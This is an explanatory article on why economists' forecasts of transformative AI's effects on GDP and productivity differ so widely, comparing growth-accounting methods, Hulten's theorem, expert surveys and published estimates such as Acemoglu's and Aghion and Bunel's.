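# Why economists struggle to model and measure transformative AI

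## What are economists trying to predict, and how far apart are they?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence (AI) able to change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Economists who study it try to predict how it would affect output, productivity, wages and employment, and how soon. Most of their published forecasts concern output or productivity. At the low end, AI adds less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity growth over a decade, while at the high end, the world economy grows by 30 percent a year. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the difficulty in comparing the projections to differing analytical frameworks. A more basic problem is that forecasters often measure different things.

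### What the statistics count

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services that a country produces for sale or through its government. Part of its yearly rise comes only from higher prices. Statisticians remove that part with a price index called the deflator, which leaves the growth of real GDP. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) defines labour productivity as GDP per hour of labour. Total factor productivity (TFP) also accounts for capital, meaning the machines, buildings and software that people work with.

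A small example shows how economists get from one to the other. An economy produces $100 billion of goods and services in one year and $105 billion in the next, while prices rise 2 percent. Real GDP has grown by about 3 percent. People worked 1 percent more hours, so labour productivity rose by about 2 percent. They also had 3 percent more capital to work with. Suppose that workers receive 60 percent of income and owners of capital 40 percent, roughly the American split. Growth accounting weights each input by its share of income:

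- extra hours explain 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points of growth
- extra capital explains 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points
- the remaining 3 − 0.6 − 1.2 = 1.2 points are TFP growth

TFP is a leftover, so it includes both better technology and anything the accountants failed to count. RAND, the American research organisation, splits labour productivity growth into better labour quality, more capital per hour and TFP. If each hour of work in the example had also become 0.5 percent more skilled, 0.3 percentage points would move from TFP to labour quality, and TFP growth would drop to 0.9 percent with no change in output.

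A 1% gain in TFP usually raises output by more than 1%, because investment becomes more profitable and firms add capital. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, whose work appears in Tom Cunningham's compendium *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), multiply a TFP gain by about 1.5 to get the long-run gain in labour productivity. Two forecasters who agree can therefore publish figures that differ by half if one reports TFP and the other reports labour productivity.

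### How a model turns inputs into output

A production function relates an economy's output to its inputs. The simplest kind has two inputs, labour and capital. AI fits awkwardly into this framework because it is a form of capital that does what only labour used to do.

Many economists therefore use a task-based model, in which output comes from many tasks and people or machines do each task, depending on which is cheaper. Korinek and colleagues give the examples of reviewing a contract and taking a patient's history. AI can enter such a model through automation, which moves a task from people to machines, or augmentation, which makes people faster at a task they keep.

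How much total output then rises depends on how well tasks can substitute for one another. Rice and pasta are substitutes for most households, because when rice gets expensive they cook more pasta and like their dinner almost as much. Bicycle frames and wheels are complements, because a factory with a thousand spare wheels still can't make a bicycle without a frame.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures this. It is the percentage change in the relative use of two tasks when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If one task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to another, at σ = 2 its relative use rises by about 20 percent, so it takes a larger share of spending. At σ = 0.5 its relative use rises by only about 5 percent, so its share of spending shrinks. Below 1, tasks are complements and the scarce ones limit output, so it matters a good deal whether σ is above or below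 1. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5 but acknowledge estimates on both sides of 1.

### What counts as transformative

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines AI as transformative when it raises TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical average, according to a summary by the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025). American TFP has grown by about 1 percent a year since the Second World War, so the threshold is 3 to 5 percent. With the multiplier of 1.5, that would mean GDP growth of very roughly 5 to 8 percent a year once capital had caught up. The definition doesn't specify how AI would raise growth, which could be through new goods and production processes, abundant cognitive labour, or new kinds of organisation.

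This definition is based on outcomes, while the more familiar term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), describes a capability, that of doing any intellectual task a human can. The same three economists drew that contrast in an earlier draft, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024), and noted that thresholds based on the share of human tasks AI can do have a weakness, because the list of human tasks keeps changing. Machines have probably taken over more than 80 percent of the work people did in 1800, but nobody today would describe the economy as 80 percent automated.

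Economists define "transformative AI" differently. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines it by capability, as systems that let machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) defines it by substitution, as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. The 2024 draft also mentions a far more demanding outcome test, output growth of at least 30 percent a year. An economy growing at 7 percent could pass the TFP test and still fall far short of the 30 percent test.

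It matters whether a forecaster defines advanced AI by its capabilities or by its economic outcomes, because AI could meet either kind of definition without meeting the other. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists to imagine "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that they forecast TFP growth of 2 percent in 2030 and 2.5 percent in 2050 under that scenario. So these economists expect something close to AGI to fall short of the threshold for transformative AI. Korinek and colleagues describe an extreme scenario in which AI does a little under half of today's cognitive work by 2030, with no rapid advance in robotics. TFP growth in that scenario reaches 7.3 percent, well past the threshold, even though humans still do most of the work.

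A capability is still useful as a starting assumption. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, describes the conference they organised in September 2025 for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research network. They asked contributors to take "a country of geniuses in a data center" as given and work out the economic result. The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and stands for millions of systems at or beyond the level of the brightest people, each working 10 to 100 times faster.

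### What a growth rate adds up to

Growth compounds, so its long-run effects are hard to work out mentally. At 2 percent a year, output doubles in 35 years, about as long as American income per person has taken to double over the past century. US GDP grew by 4.7 percent in 1999, the fastest year of the dot-com boom, and at that rate the economy would double in fifteen years. Over the same period, it would grow tenfold at 16.6 percent a year and about fiftyfold at 30 percent.

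The 16.6 percent case corresponds to the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. In that scenario, GDP growth reaches 15.4 percent in 2030 when measured as a change in logarithms, or about 16.6 percent as an ordinary annual rate.

A higher level of output is also different from lasting faster growth. The investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7 percent over ten years. That is a little under 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year for a decade, after which the extra growth may stop. Growth of 7 percent *every* year would nearly double output in the same time.

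### The forecasts side by side

Cunningham's compendium lists 14 forecasts published between 2023 and 2025. The smallest effect comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the largest from GATE, a model built at the research group Epoch AI. Estimates in between come from the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a policy research group at the University of Pennsylvania), the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), Goldman Sachs, and Anton Korinek with Donghyun Suh. The survey by Karger and colleagues and the scenarios by Korinek, Jones and their co-authors are more recent, both from 2026.

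| Source | Date | Horizon | Effect as published | Approximate extra GDP growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | 10 years | US TFP higher by at most 0.71% in total | 0.1 |
| Penn Wharton | 2025 | to 2035 | US productivity and GDP higher by 1.5% in total | 0.15 |
| OECD | 2024 | 10 years | US TFP growth up 0.25 to 0.6 points a year | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Karger and colleagues, median of every group | 2026 | to 2050 | US GDP growth of 2.5% a year | 0.5 to 0.8 |
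| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | 10 years after wide adoption | US labour productivity growth up 1.5 points a year | 1.5 |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, if AI progress is rapid | 2026 | 2050 | US GDP growth of 3.5% a year | 1.8 |
| Korinek and colleagues, three scenarios | 2026 | 2030 | US GDP growth of 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4% a year | 0.4, 3.4 or 13.4 |
| Korinek and Suh | 2024 | full automation within 20 years | GDP growth of about 18% a year | 16 |
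| Epoch AI (GATE) | 2025 | by 2035 | world output growth of 30% a year | 27 |

The last column uses rough conversions. It multiplies TFP gains by 1.5, holding hours of work constant. Where a source gives total growth, the column subtracts growth without AI, which is 2 percent for most entries, 3 percent for the world economy, and the official baselines of 2.0 and 1.7 percent for the survey. Cunningham enters the 18 and 30 percent figures as *excess* growth, although both are total growth rates, so his top entries look slightly larger.

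Acemoglu's 0.71 percent is a ten-year total, while Korinek's 18 percent is an annual rate. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares them directly and calls the gap 25-fold. Per year, the gap is about 250-fold. It is still around 150-fold after converting TFP to GDP and subtracting ordinary growth.

Some differences remain however the figures are converted, because some are growth rates reached late in a scenario and others are averages. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent is a growth rate the economy reaches late in the scenario. Cunningham's *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025) reports the same forecast as GDP tripling over 15 years, an average of about 7.6 percent a year. Korinek and colleagues' 15.4 percent is likewise growth over the final twelve months, by which time GDP is 32 percent above its path without AI. Acemoglu's figure, however,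 is an average over a decade.

Nor does every row record what somebody expects to happen. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, has said that he does not personally predict average growth of 30 percent in the United States over the next ten years. The survey comes closest to recording actual expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study, counts 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy research, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 members of the public. The median in every group was 2.5 percent, so as a record of central expectations the table exaggerates the disagreement. (The gap between 2.5 percent and the official baselines is also only a loose guide to AI's effect, since respondents may differ from the official forecasters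 about other things too.)

Economists' forecasts differ more when the survey asks them to assume rapid AI progress. Karger and colleagues find that experts' long-run disagreement comes mainly from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI will progress. If that is right, news of a more capable system will not by itself bring the forecasts together.

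Forecasts also seem to depend on how researchers ask the question. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much time it will save. When they ran the answers through their model, the median result was GDP growth of 5.3 percent in 2030. Karger and colleagues asked the public for GDP growth directly and got 2.5 percent. The surveys differ in sample and date, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the gap suggests that much of the disagreement is about how AI capabilities translate into growth.

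Economists have no shared model for that step. In many forecasts, assumptions about how many tasks AI can affect and whether it will keep improving also limit the result in advance. Almost every figure in the table is stated in GDP or productivity, which may miss much of what AI changes. Agrawal and colleagues call this last problem the "AI measurement gap", following work by the economists Coyle and Poquiz. It would remain even if every forecaster used the same model.

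## Why has research concentrated on present-day AI?

Economists held two workshops on transformative AI in September 2025. One was the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference at Stanford on 18 and 19 September (NBER, *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop, Fall 2025*, 2025). Erik Brynjolfsson opened it by asking contributors to "suspend disbelief", as Agrawal and colleagues recount. Tom Cunningham, who wrote an account of both workshops, judged that about half of the NBER papers were in effect about capabilities AI already had.

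He reports that participants gave four reasons for this. They doubted that AI would progress quickly, thought existing AI was important enough to study, found the theory of transformative AI less interesting, and feared looking credulous.

### How good are the reasons?

Economists don't seem to doubt fast progress much more than other people do. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists on average gave a 61 percent chance of "moderate" or "rapid" AI progress by 2030, compared with 62 percent among AI experts. Even moderate progress would mean AI that can do almost any freelance software job that takes an experienced person five days. Economists gave a 14 percent chance of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most tasks. Given those odds, it makes sense that most economists work on nearer prospects, but it is harder to see why so few study the rapid scenario.

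*Economists, mobilize*, by Joel Becker, a former economist who now studies AI capabilities, quotes an argument by Cunningham that starts from similar odds. Cunningham sees a more than 10 percent chance that AI will outperform people at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years. He thinks this would be an unprecedented shock to society, and concludes that economists should treat it as urgently as the Second World War or COVID. The economists in the survey nearly accept those odds but expect a smaller shock, forecasting only modestly faster growth even under rapid progress.

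The case for studying existing AI is stronger. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI (those where AI could do or speed up much of the work) fell 13 percent relative to other workers. Governments may need to respond to such changes whatever happens later, and existing AI is the only kind anyone can measure. Becker thinks studies of "yesterday's AI" are a distraction. He would rather economists worked out when AI will sharply speed up AI research, how soon superintelligence might follow, and how governments should respond. A study of existing AI can still inform those questions if it measures something likely to carry over to better systems, such as how quickly firms reorganise around a new tool, rather than something that probably won't, such as the minutes a 2023 chatbot saved.

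The theory isn't obviously dull, since the NBER contributors who accepted the premise found other questions to study. Perhaps it seems dull because a machine able to do everything a worker can for $2 an hour would hold wages to about $2, and the usual questions about which skills go with which machines would disappear. One of the other questions concerns Friedrich Hayek's argument that markets beat central planning because the knowledge planners need is scattered among millions of people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask what happens to that argument once AI can collect and process such knowledge. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet model an economy in which AI passes information on so well that people lose the incentive to produce any.

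Fear of looking credulous is harder to assess, because people who feel it tend to keep quiet. Becker says he knows tenured professors in top-ten departments who privately agree with him. He hopes for a "preference cascade", in which a few people state a view that many hold privately and the rest then feel free to state it too.

In his paper for the NBER conference, Charles (Chad) Jones estimates how much to spend on reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity, a subject that invites this fear. He uses ordinary cost-benefit analysis. American regulators commonly value a statistical life at $10 million or more, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person. Spread over ten years, that would be roughly 11 percent of GDP a year. Jones's baseline is around 16 percent, and he finds that the right figure probably exceeds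 1 percent, as Agrawal and colleagues summarise. The range is wide, and the right figure depends a good deal on how much of the risk spending can remove, which nobody knows.

Fear is only part of the explanation. Cunningham (2026) admits in *Taking AGI Literally* that he had read the arguments without absorbing them, and that in two years of work on the economics of AI he had never really asked what the world would be like if computers could do everything humans can.

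### Data and delay

Academic economics also rewards work that is hard to do on a hypothetical technology. Empirical economists prize identification, which means separating the effect of one cause from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. For example, Humlum and Vestergaard found a fall in early-career employment in Denmark much like the American one. They checked whether the fall was larger at firms that had adopted generative AI and found no strong link. No economy has transformative AI, so economists can't make that comparison for it. They can reason from a model or extrapolate, as climate economists do when they estimate damage in 2100. But climate economists start from physical models of warming, and economists of AI have no comparably standard measure of what AI can do.

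Publication is slow as well. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, but *Science* didn't publish Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of which tasks such a model could speed up until 2024. In 2026, Karger and colleagues were still using those ratings to measure exposure. They also observe that generative AI spreads too fast for the usual data collection cycles to keep up.

### Does economic training mislead people about AI?

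In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) thinks the problem starts with economics education. He concedes that textbook concepts work well for most things, but his concern is AGI, meaning chips, software and robots that could do what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies and learning new skills. He accepts that AGI doesn't exist yet.

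Byrnes first objects to the words "labour" and "capital". Students learn to think of capital as equipment that people use, but AGI would be capital that could start its own company. Economists can reply that their equations don't depend on this picture. Trammell and Korinek review models in which capital replaces labour entirely, and a modeller could also divide inputs into physical action and information processing, which would put a brain and a chip in the same category. But Byrnes is concerned with intuitions, which can still mislead an economist who never uses such a model.

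He also objects to the habit of assuming that markets settle down. In most product markets, firms add supply until the price falls to the cost of making one more unit. Byrnes thinks the market for AGI would behave differently because two familiar regularities would apply at once:

- A growing workforce keeps finding useful things to do, so the value of AGI's work would hold up as the number of systems rose.
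- Producers get better with experience, so the cost of each system would fall.

Suppose an AGI system costs $50,000 to build and earns $60,000 a year. Its owner builds more of them. If each still earns $60,000 and the cost drops to $40,000, the next one is an even better investment, which leads to more building. Byrnes cites humanity's growth from a few thousand hominins to 8 billion people as a precedent.

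One reply is that an economy can grow quickly and still be in equilibrium. Supply can equal demand every day while the economy doubles every year, and growth theorists routinely model such paths. A more serious objection is that costs may *rise* with scale if chips or electricity run short, in which case the scarcest input limits growth. Byrnes expects AGI to design ways around shortages. That may be right, but the argument doesn't establish how quickly AGI could do this, which matters enormously.

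Byrnes warns that the world could change beyond recognition while measured GDP growth stayed unremarkable, and many economists who work on measurement would agree.

Byrnes's last point is about force. Introductory courses teach that both sides gain from trade compared with isolation, but he notes that a sufficiently powerful party might gain more by killing the other side and taking its property. He says that people who have never studied economics immediately ask what AGI would want and who would hold power, while economists classify it as capital and stop asking. This criticism is too harsh, since economists have a literature on conflict and know that gains from trade depend on secure property. Jones's paper is about extinction, and some economists in the survey named existential risk and social unrest as possible drags on GDP. Still, these concerns rarely enter the growth forecasts.

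Economists' caution also has fair support in the historical record. Karger and colleagues note that the information technology boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 percentage points to annual American TFP growth, a welcome gain but not a new economic era. Respondents to their survey pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to show up in productivity, and that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. But those technologies left people with plenty of work that machines couldn't do. The record is a weaker guide to the technology Byrnes is asking about, which might leave people little such work.

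If economic training were the main problem, people without it should make very different forecasts.

### What do economists and AI experts disagree about?

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts to take their survey, and 147, or about 3 percent, finished it. They kept the 121 who met their criteria. Answering took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. The 69 economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the list of especially well-known names. Reweighting the answers for experience and region made little difference.

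Each respondent gave the odds of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and then forecast the economy under each scenario. The ranges below run from the median 10th-percentile forecast to the median 90th-percentile forecast.

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | GDP growth in 2030 if rapid | GDP growth in 2050 if rapid | Range for 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
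| AI experts | 62% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3 to 9.3% |
| Accurate forecasters | 55% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| General public | 59% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5 to 7.1% |

Economists and AI experts barely differ about the technology. They differ more about its effects, and economists have the lowest forecast for 2050, as Byrnes would expect. But even the AI experts' median is less than two percentage points higher, and nowhere near 30 percent. Most of them were not economists, so training can't be the whole explanation for modest forecasts. (The AI experts include 25 policy researchers as well as 27 people from industry, and people with the most extreme expectations may be missing.)

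Disagreement within each group is larger than disagreement between groups. Cunningham had argued in his compendium of forecasts that the quarrel was mainly about how fast AI would improve. To check, Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2030 and divided the variance, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes spread, into four parts:

- 78.7 percent came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario.
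- 16.1 percent came from disagreement among economists about growth within the same scenario.
- 4.9 percent came from each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario would occur.
- 0.3 percent came from disagreement among economists about which scenario would occur.

Their conclusion that economists mostly disagree about economic effects rests on comparing 16.1 with 0.3.

Disagreement about AI progress can produce little variance in growth forecasts among people who think AI makes little difference to growth. One economist might give rapid progress a 20 percent chance and another 7 percent, roughly the upper and lower quartiles in the survey. If both expect growth of 3.3 percent with rapid progress and 2.3 percent without it, their overall forecasts differ by 0.13 percentage points. If both expected 30 percent growth with rapid progress, their forecasts would differ by 3.6 points. So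 Cunningham could be right about people who expect advanced AI to have enormous effects, and Karger and colleagues could be right about the economists they surveyed, few of whom expect such effects.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in their survey. Respondents may have pictured different AI systems when forecasting under "rapid" progress, which could make a disagreement about AI look like one about economics. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, and respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to it. A short time later, in February 2026, a separate panel of experts gave rapid progress higher odds than the survey's respondents had, but made similar economic forecasts.

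### The shift in 2025 and 2026

Economists' attention has shifted, though their forecasts have changed little. According to a *New York Times* report quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, most economists still see little evidence that AI is disrupting the job market, but they have begun to take the possibility seriously and worry that policymakers are unprepared.

The research agenda by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal came out in the same month as the workshops. It lists nine "grand challenges": economic growth, innovation, income distribution, decision-making power, geoeconomics (economic rivalry between states), information flows, AI safety, human well-being and the transition itself. New Economics Papers (2025), a regular list of new research, included it on 29 September with four other papers on AI. One of the four, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, was on the same subject. Stanford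 now has a course on it, with lectures on existential risk and growth, social welfare and AI governance.

The NBER volume from the September conference contains sixteen studies. Its 2019 predecessor dealt mainly with AI built for narrow tasks, although people were already considering AI that could do more. At the 2017 conference that led to the earlier book, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said he thought computers would eventually do almost everything people can do.

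Several of the new studies do model transformative AI. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb divide knowledge workers into those who apply existing knowledge and "geniuses" who create it, and let AI supply geniuses in large numbers. Firms waste them at first, because managers have designed most workflows to avoid the unusual problems that geniuses are good at. The gains come after firms redesign the work. Pascual Restrepo finds that wages could settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a person's work, while labour's share of income falls towards zero. Korinek and Lockwood find that the best tax rate on autonomous AI systems depends on how patient people are, not on how productive the AI is.

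Other studies focus more on the present. Manning and Aguirre count 7.2 million American workers who are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt. Most of them hold clerical or administrative jobs. The count is useful, but it covers today's workforce and occupations.

The most public sign of the shift came on 13 July 2026 with Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement that Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham organised. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, gives its three claims:

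- AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years.
- This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time, with risks such as large-scale job loss and opportunities such as much higher living standards.
- Economists, policymakers and technology leaders should start at once on two jobs: working out the economics of transformative AI, and creating rules, incentives and institutions that steer it towards complementing people.

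More than 200 people initially signed the warning, including 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days later the number was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The laureates included Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman, Ben Bernanke and Daron Acemoglu, whose forecast is the lowest in Cunningham's compendium.

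Acemoglu's signature shows that the wording is compatible with very different forecasts. An economist can accept that AI *may* become radically more powerful and still expect it to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. When he signed, Acemoglu stressed the need to redirect AI so that it works for workers and society, which he could want under almost any forecast. Korinek described the profession as "driving in the fog".

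The statement and the agenda are calls for research, and the agenda is specific about what research is needed. The volume goes further, but its models start from different descriptions of what AI can do, and they mostly show which way wages, taxes or firms would move, not when or by how much. *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025), written a few weeks after the workshops, still puts more forecasts of economic impact at the top of its list of what the field needs. Several forecasts that policymakers already have, including those by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel, are based on ratings of what GPT-4 could do.

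## How do the modest forecasts reach their numbers?

The lowest forecast in Cunningham's compendium comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which multiplies four numbers: the share of work that AI could affect, the share of that work where using AI would be profitable, the labour it would save, and labour's share of the cost. The paper first circulated as a draft in April 2024, and two months later Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own numbers into the same formula and got an answer ten times as large.

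### Hulten's theorem

The formula comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When a technology makes some tasks cheaper, TFP rises by roughly the savings on those tasks, weighted by how much the economy spends on them:

TFP gain ≈ share of GDP spent on affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

If a country with a GDP of $100 billion spends $5 billion on bookkeeping, software that cuts that cost by 20 percent lets it produce as much as before with $1 billion less in resources. Its TFP is then about 1 percent higher. This result is the same whether the software replaces bookkeepers or helps them work faster, because only the saving enters the formula.

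Firms may respond by ordering more bookkeeping now that it is cheap, and some bookkeepers will move to other jobs. Hulten showed that these responses add very little if the change is small and the economy is efficient, because workers and machines already earn about as much in one use as they would in the next best. His theorem holds for any technology with constant returns to scale, where doubling every input doubles output. Acemoglu therefore doesn't need to know how easily one task substitutes for another (σ), which helps because estimates of σ vary so much.

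### Acemoglu's four inputs

Acemoglu estimates the share of exposed work using data from Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, a database of American occupations. One of their indices estimates how much of each task AI could take over, in steps of 25 percent. Acemoglu counts a task as exposed only if its rating is above 50 percent. He then combines tasks into occupations and weights each occupation by its total wages. Exposed work comes to 20 percent of wages, which he treats as 20 percent of GDP. Ratings like these are rough, but most forecasters have no better data.

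Even where AI could do a task, using it may cost more than it saves. Svanberg and colleagues worked out the costs in detail for computer vision (software that interprets images) and found that American firms would gain from automating 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu applies that percentage to all exposed work, including writing and programming, which leaves 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent of GDP affected within ten years. He concedes in a footnote that this is "not an innocuous step" and explains that he had no such estimate for other kinds of AI.

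The labour saving comes from experiments with early AI assistants. Acemoglu discusses three:

- Peng and colleagues asked freelance programmers to build a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished 55.8 percent faster.
- Noy and Zhang gave white-collar workers writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as press releases. Those with ChatGPT finished 40 percent faster, and graders scored their work 18 percent higher.
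- Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed customer service staff as their employer introduced an AI assistant. Staff who had it resolved queries about 14 percent faster, although the best fifth of them didn't improve at all.

He leaves out the programming result, on the grounds that the task was too narrow, and averages 40 and 14 to get 27 percent. This is a saving in labour, but the work also uses capital such as computers and offices. With labour at 53.5 percent of the cost, a 27 percent labour saving lowers the total cost of a task by 14.4 percent. Multiplying everything gives:

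0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66 percent over ten years

That is just under 0.07 percentage points a year. The April 2024 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gave a ceiling of 0.71 percent, which many people still cite. The whole difference comes from the draft's use of a 57 percent labour share.

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent is probably too high and puts the gain below 0.53 percent, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and where anyone can tell good work from bad. He expects AI to save less on hard tasks, where the right decision depends heavily on context and a system has no objective measure of success to learn from. Choosing which of a company's products to discontinue is harder than writing a press release about the choice. To bring 0.66 down to 0.53, the average saving has to fall by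 a fifth. That would happen if, for example, a little over a quarter of the affected work were hard and AI saved only a quarter as much on it as on easy work.

He says it is impossible to estimate the inputs accurately and asks readers to treat the results as suggestive.

### Ten times the answer from the same formula

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two forecasts and lets readers try their own inputs online. The first four columns of the table below follow that comparison. The last column shows what Acemoglu's 0.66 percent becomes if one of his four inputs is replaced with Aghion and Bunel's.

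| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's ten-year gain with this change alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 | |

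Exposure accounts for nearly half of the gap on a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios that multiply. The share of tasks where AI is cost-effective accounts for another third.

Aghion and Bunel's choice of exposure figure is also the hardest to defend. Two of the studies they review rate individual tasks and find that 18.5 and 19.9 percent are exposed, which agrees with Acemoglu. Aghion and Bunel use 60 percent, a figure from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated the abilities that jobs require. This figure isn't a share of GDP. Aghion and Bunel argue that the GDP share is probably similar, but they give little reason for preferring the 60 percent to the task-based figures.

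They have a better case on profitability. The 23 percent in Svanberg and colleagues' study is the share of tasks worth automating at current costs, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues also calculated that about half of the exposed tasks would be worth automating after a decade if costs fell by 22 percent a year, which was Besiroglu and Hobbhahn's estimate for the cost of computing. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80 percent.

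The gap in labour savings comes partly from a disagreement about one experiment. Aghion and Bunel point out that the 14 percent gain in customer service was for the first month, and that it settled at around 25 percent after three months. They average 25 with the other two results, including the programming one that Acemoglu drops, and get 40 percent. Their formula gives 0.07 percentage points a year, the same as Acemoglu's estimate, if they use the lowest value they consider plausible for every input, and 1.24 if they use the highest. Their central estimate is 0.68.

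Other economists sometimes cite a higher number. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) give Aghion and Bunel's forecast as about 1 percentage point a year. This could come from either of two places. Aghion and Bunel also make a separate estimate from history, without the formula:

- Electricity raised the growth of labour productivity in Europe from 1.8 to 3.1 percent a year, a gain of 1.3 points.
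- Computers and the internet raised it in the United States from 1.4 to 2.2 percent, a gain of 0.8 points.

The figure of 1 could be the approximate middle of that range, or it could come from multiplying 0.68, a TFP figure, by 1.5 to get labour productivity, which gives 1.02. The second explanation fits slightly better, because Filippucci and colleagues compare forecasts of labour productivity and list Acemoglu's as 0.1, which is about 0.07 multiplied by 1.5 (though 0.07 also rounds to 0.1). Either way, people who cite 0.7 or 1 are describing the same short paper correctly. The historical estimate is less informative than it looks because it assumes that AI will resemble electricity or the internet.

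*Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), a more detailed study in the same tradition, reached a similar estimate. It modeled 65 American industries separately and found that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth. The estimated gains were largest in knowledge-intensive services and smallest in manual work.

### What the assumptions rule out

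Acemoglu's formula has no time variable. Its user chooses which tasks AI can do and how much it saves on each, so the only change over the ten-year forecast is that firms adopt AI. Aghion and Bunel let AI get cheaper, but they also take the exposed tasks and the saving per task as given. They therefore expect the boost to growth to be temporary, ending once the whole economy has adopted AI.

This limits the possible gain, however widely firms adopt AI. If every firm in America used AI on all of Acemoglu's exposed tasks, and it did the work at no cost, the formula would give 0.20 × 1 × 1 × 0.535, a gain of about 11 percent over ten years. If AI could instead help with every task in the economy, but still saved only 27 percent of the labour, the gain would be about 14 percent. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's threshold for transformative AI is TFP growth of at least 3 percent a year. That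 is about 2 points above normal, which adds up to roughly 22 percent over a decade. Even full adoption can't produce a gain that large unless AI can both help with more tasks and save more on each one.

Acemoglu does give reasons for holding AI's capabilities and costs constant. The capability ratings he uses go a little beyond GPT-4 itself, because they allow for software that developers might build on top of such a model. He ignores a broader set of ratings because he considers it unrealistic for the near future. On costs, he argues that doubling computing power doesn't make AI half as expensive, since returns diminish, other inputs run short and the current design of AI systems has limits. This is a good argument against assuming that costs halve every year, but a much weaker one for assuming that they don't fall at all, particularly as the 22 percent estimate measures the cost of computing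 directly. Acemoglu considers falling costs in a robustness check but leaves them out of his headline number.

Korinek and colleagues also use Hulten's theorem, but they let the inputs change over time. In their model, AI affects more tasks every year, firms use it for more of the work, and it saves more each time they use it. By 2030 in the extreme scenario, AI affects 50 percent of tasks, weighted by wages, firms use it for 60 percent of that work, and output per unit of cost more than doubles where they use it. TFP rises 13.4 percent in six years, about twenty times what Acemoglu expects in ten. In the modest scenario, it rises 0.7 percent. A forecast based on Hulten's theorem can therefore be large or small, depending on its inputs.

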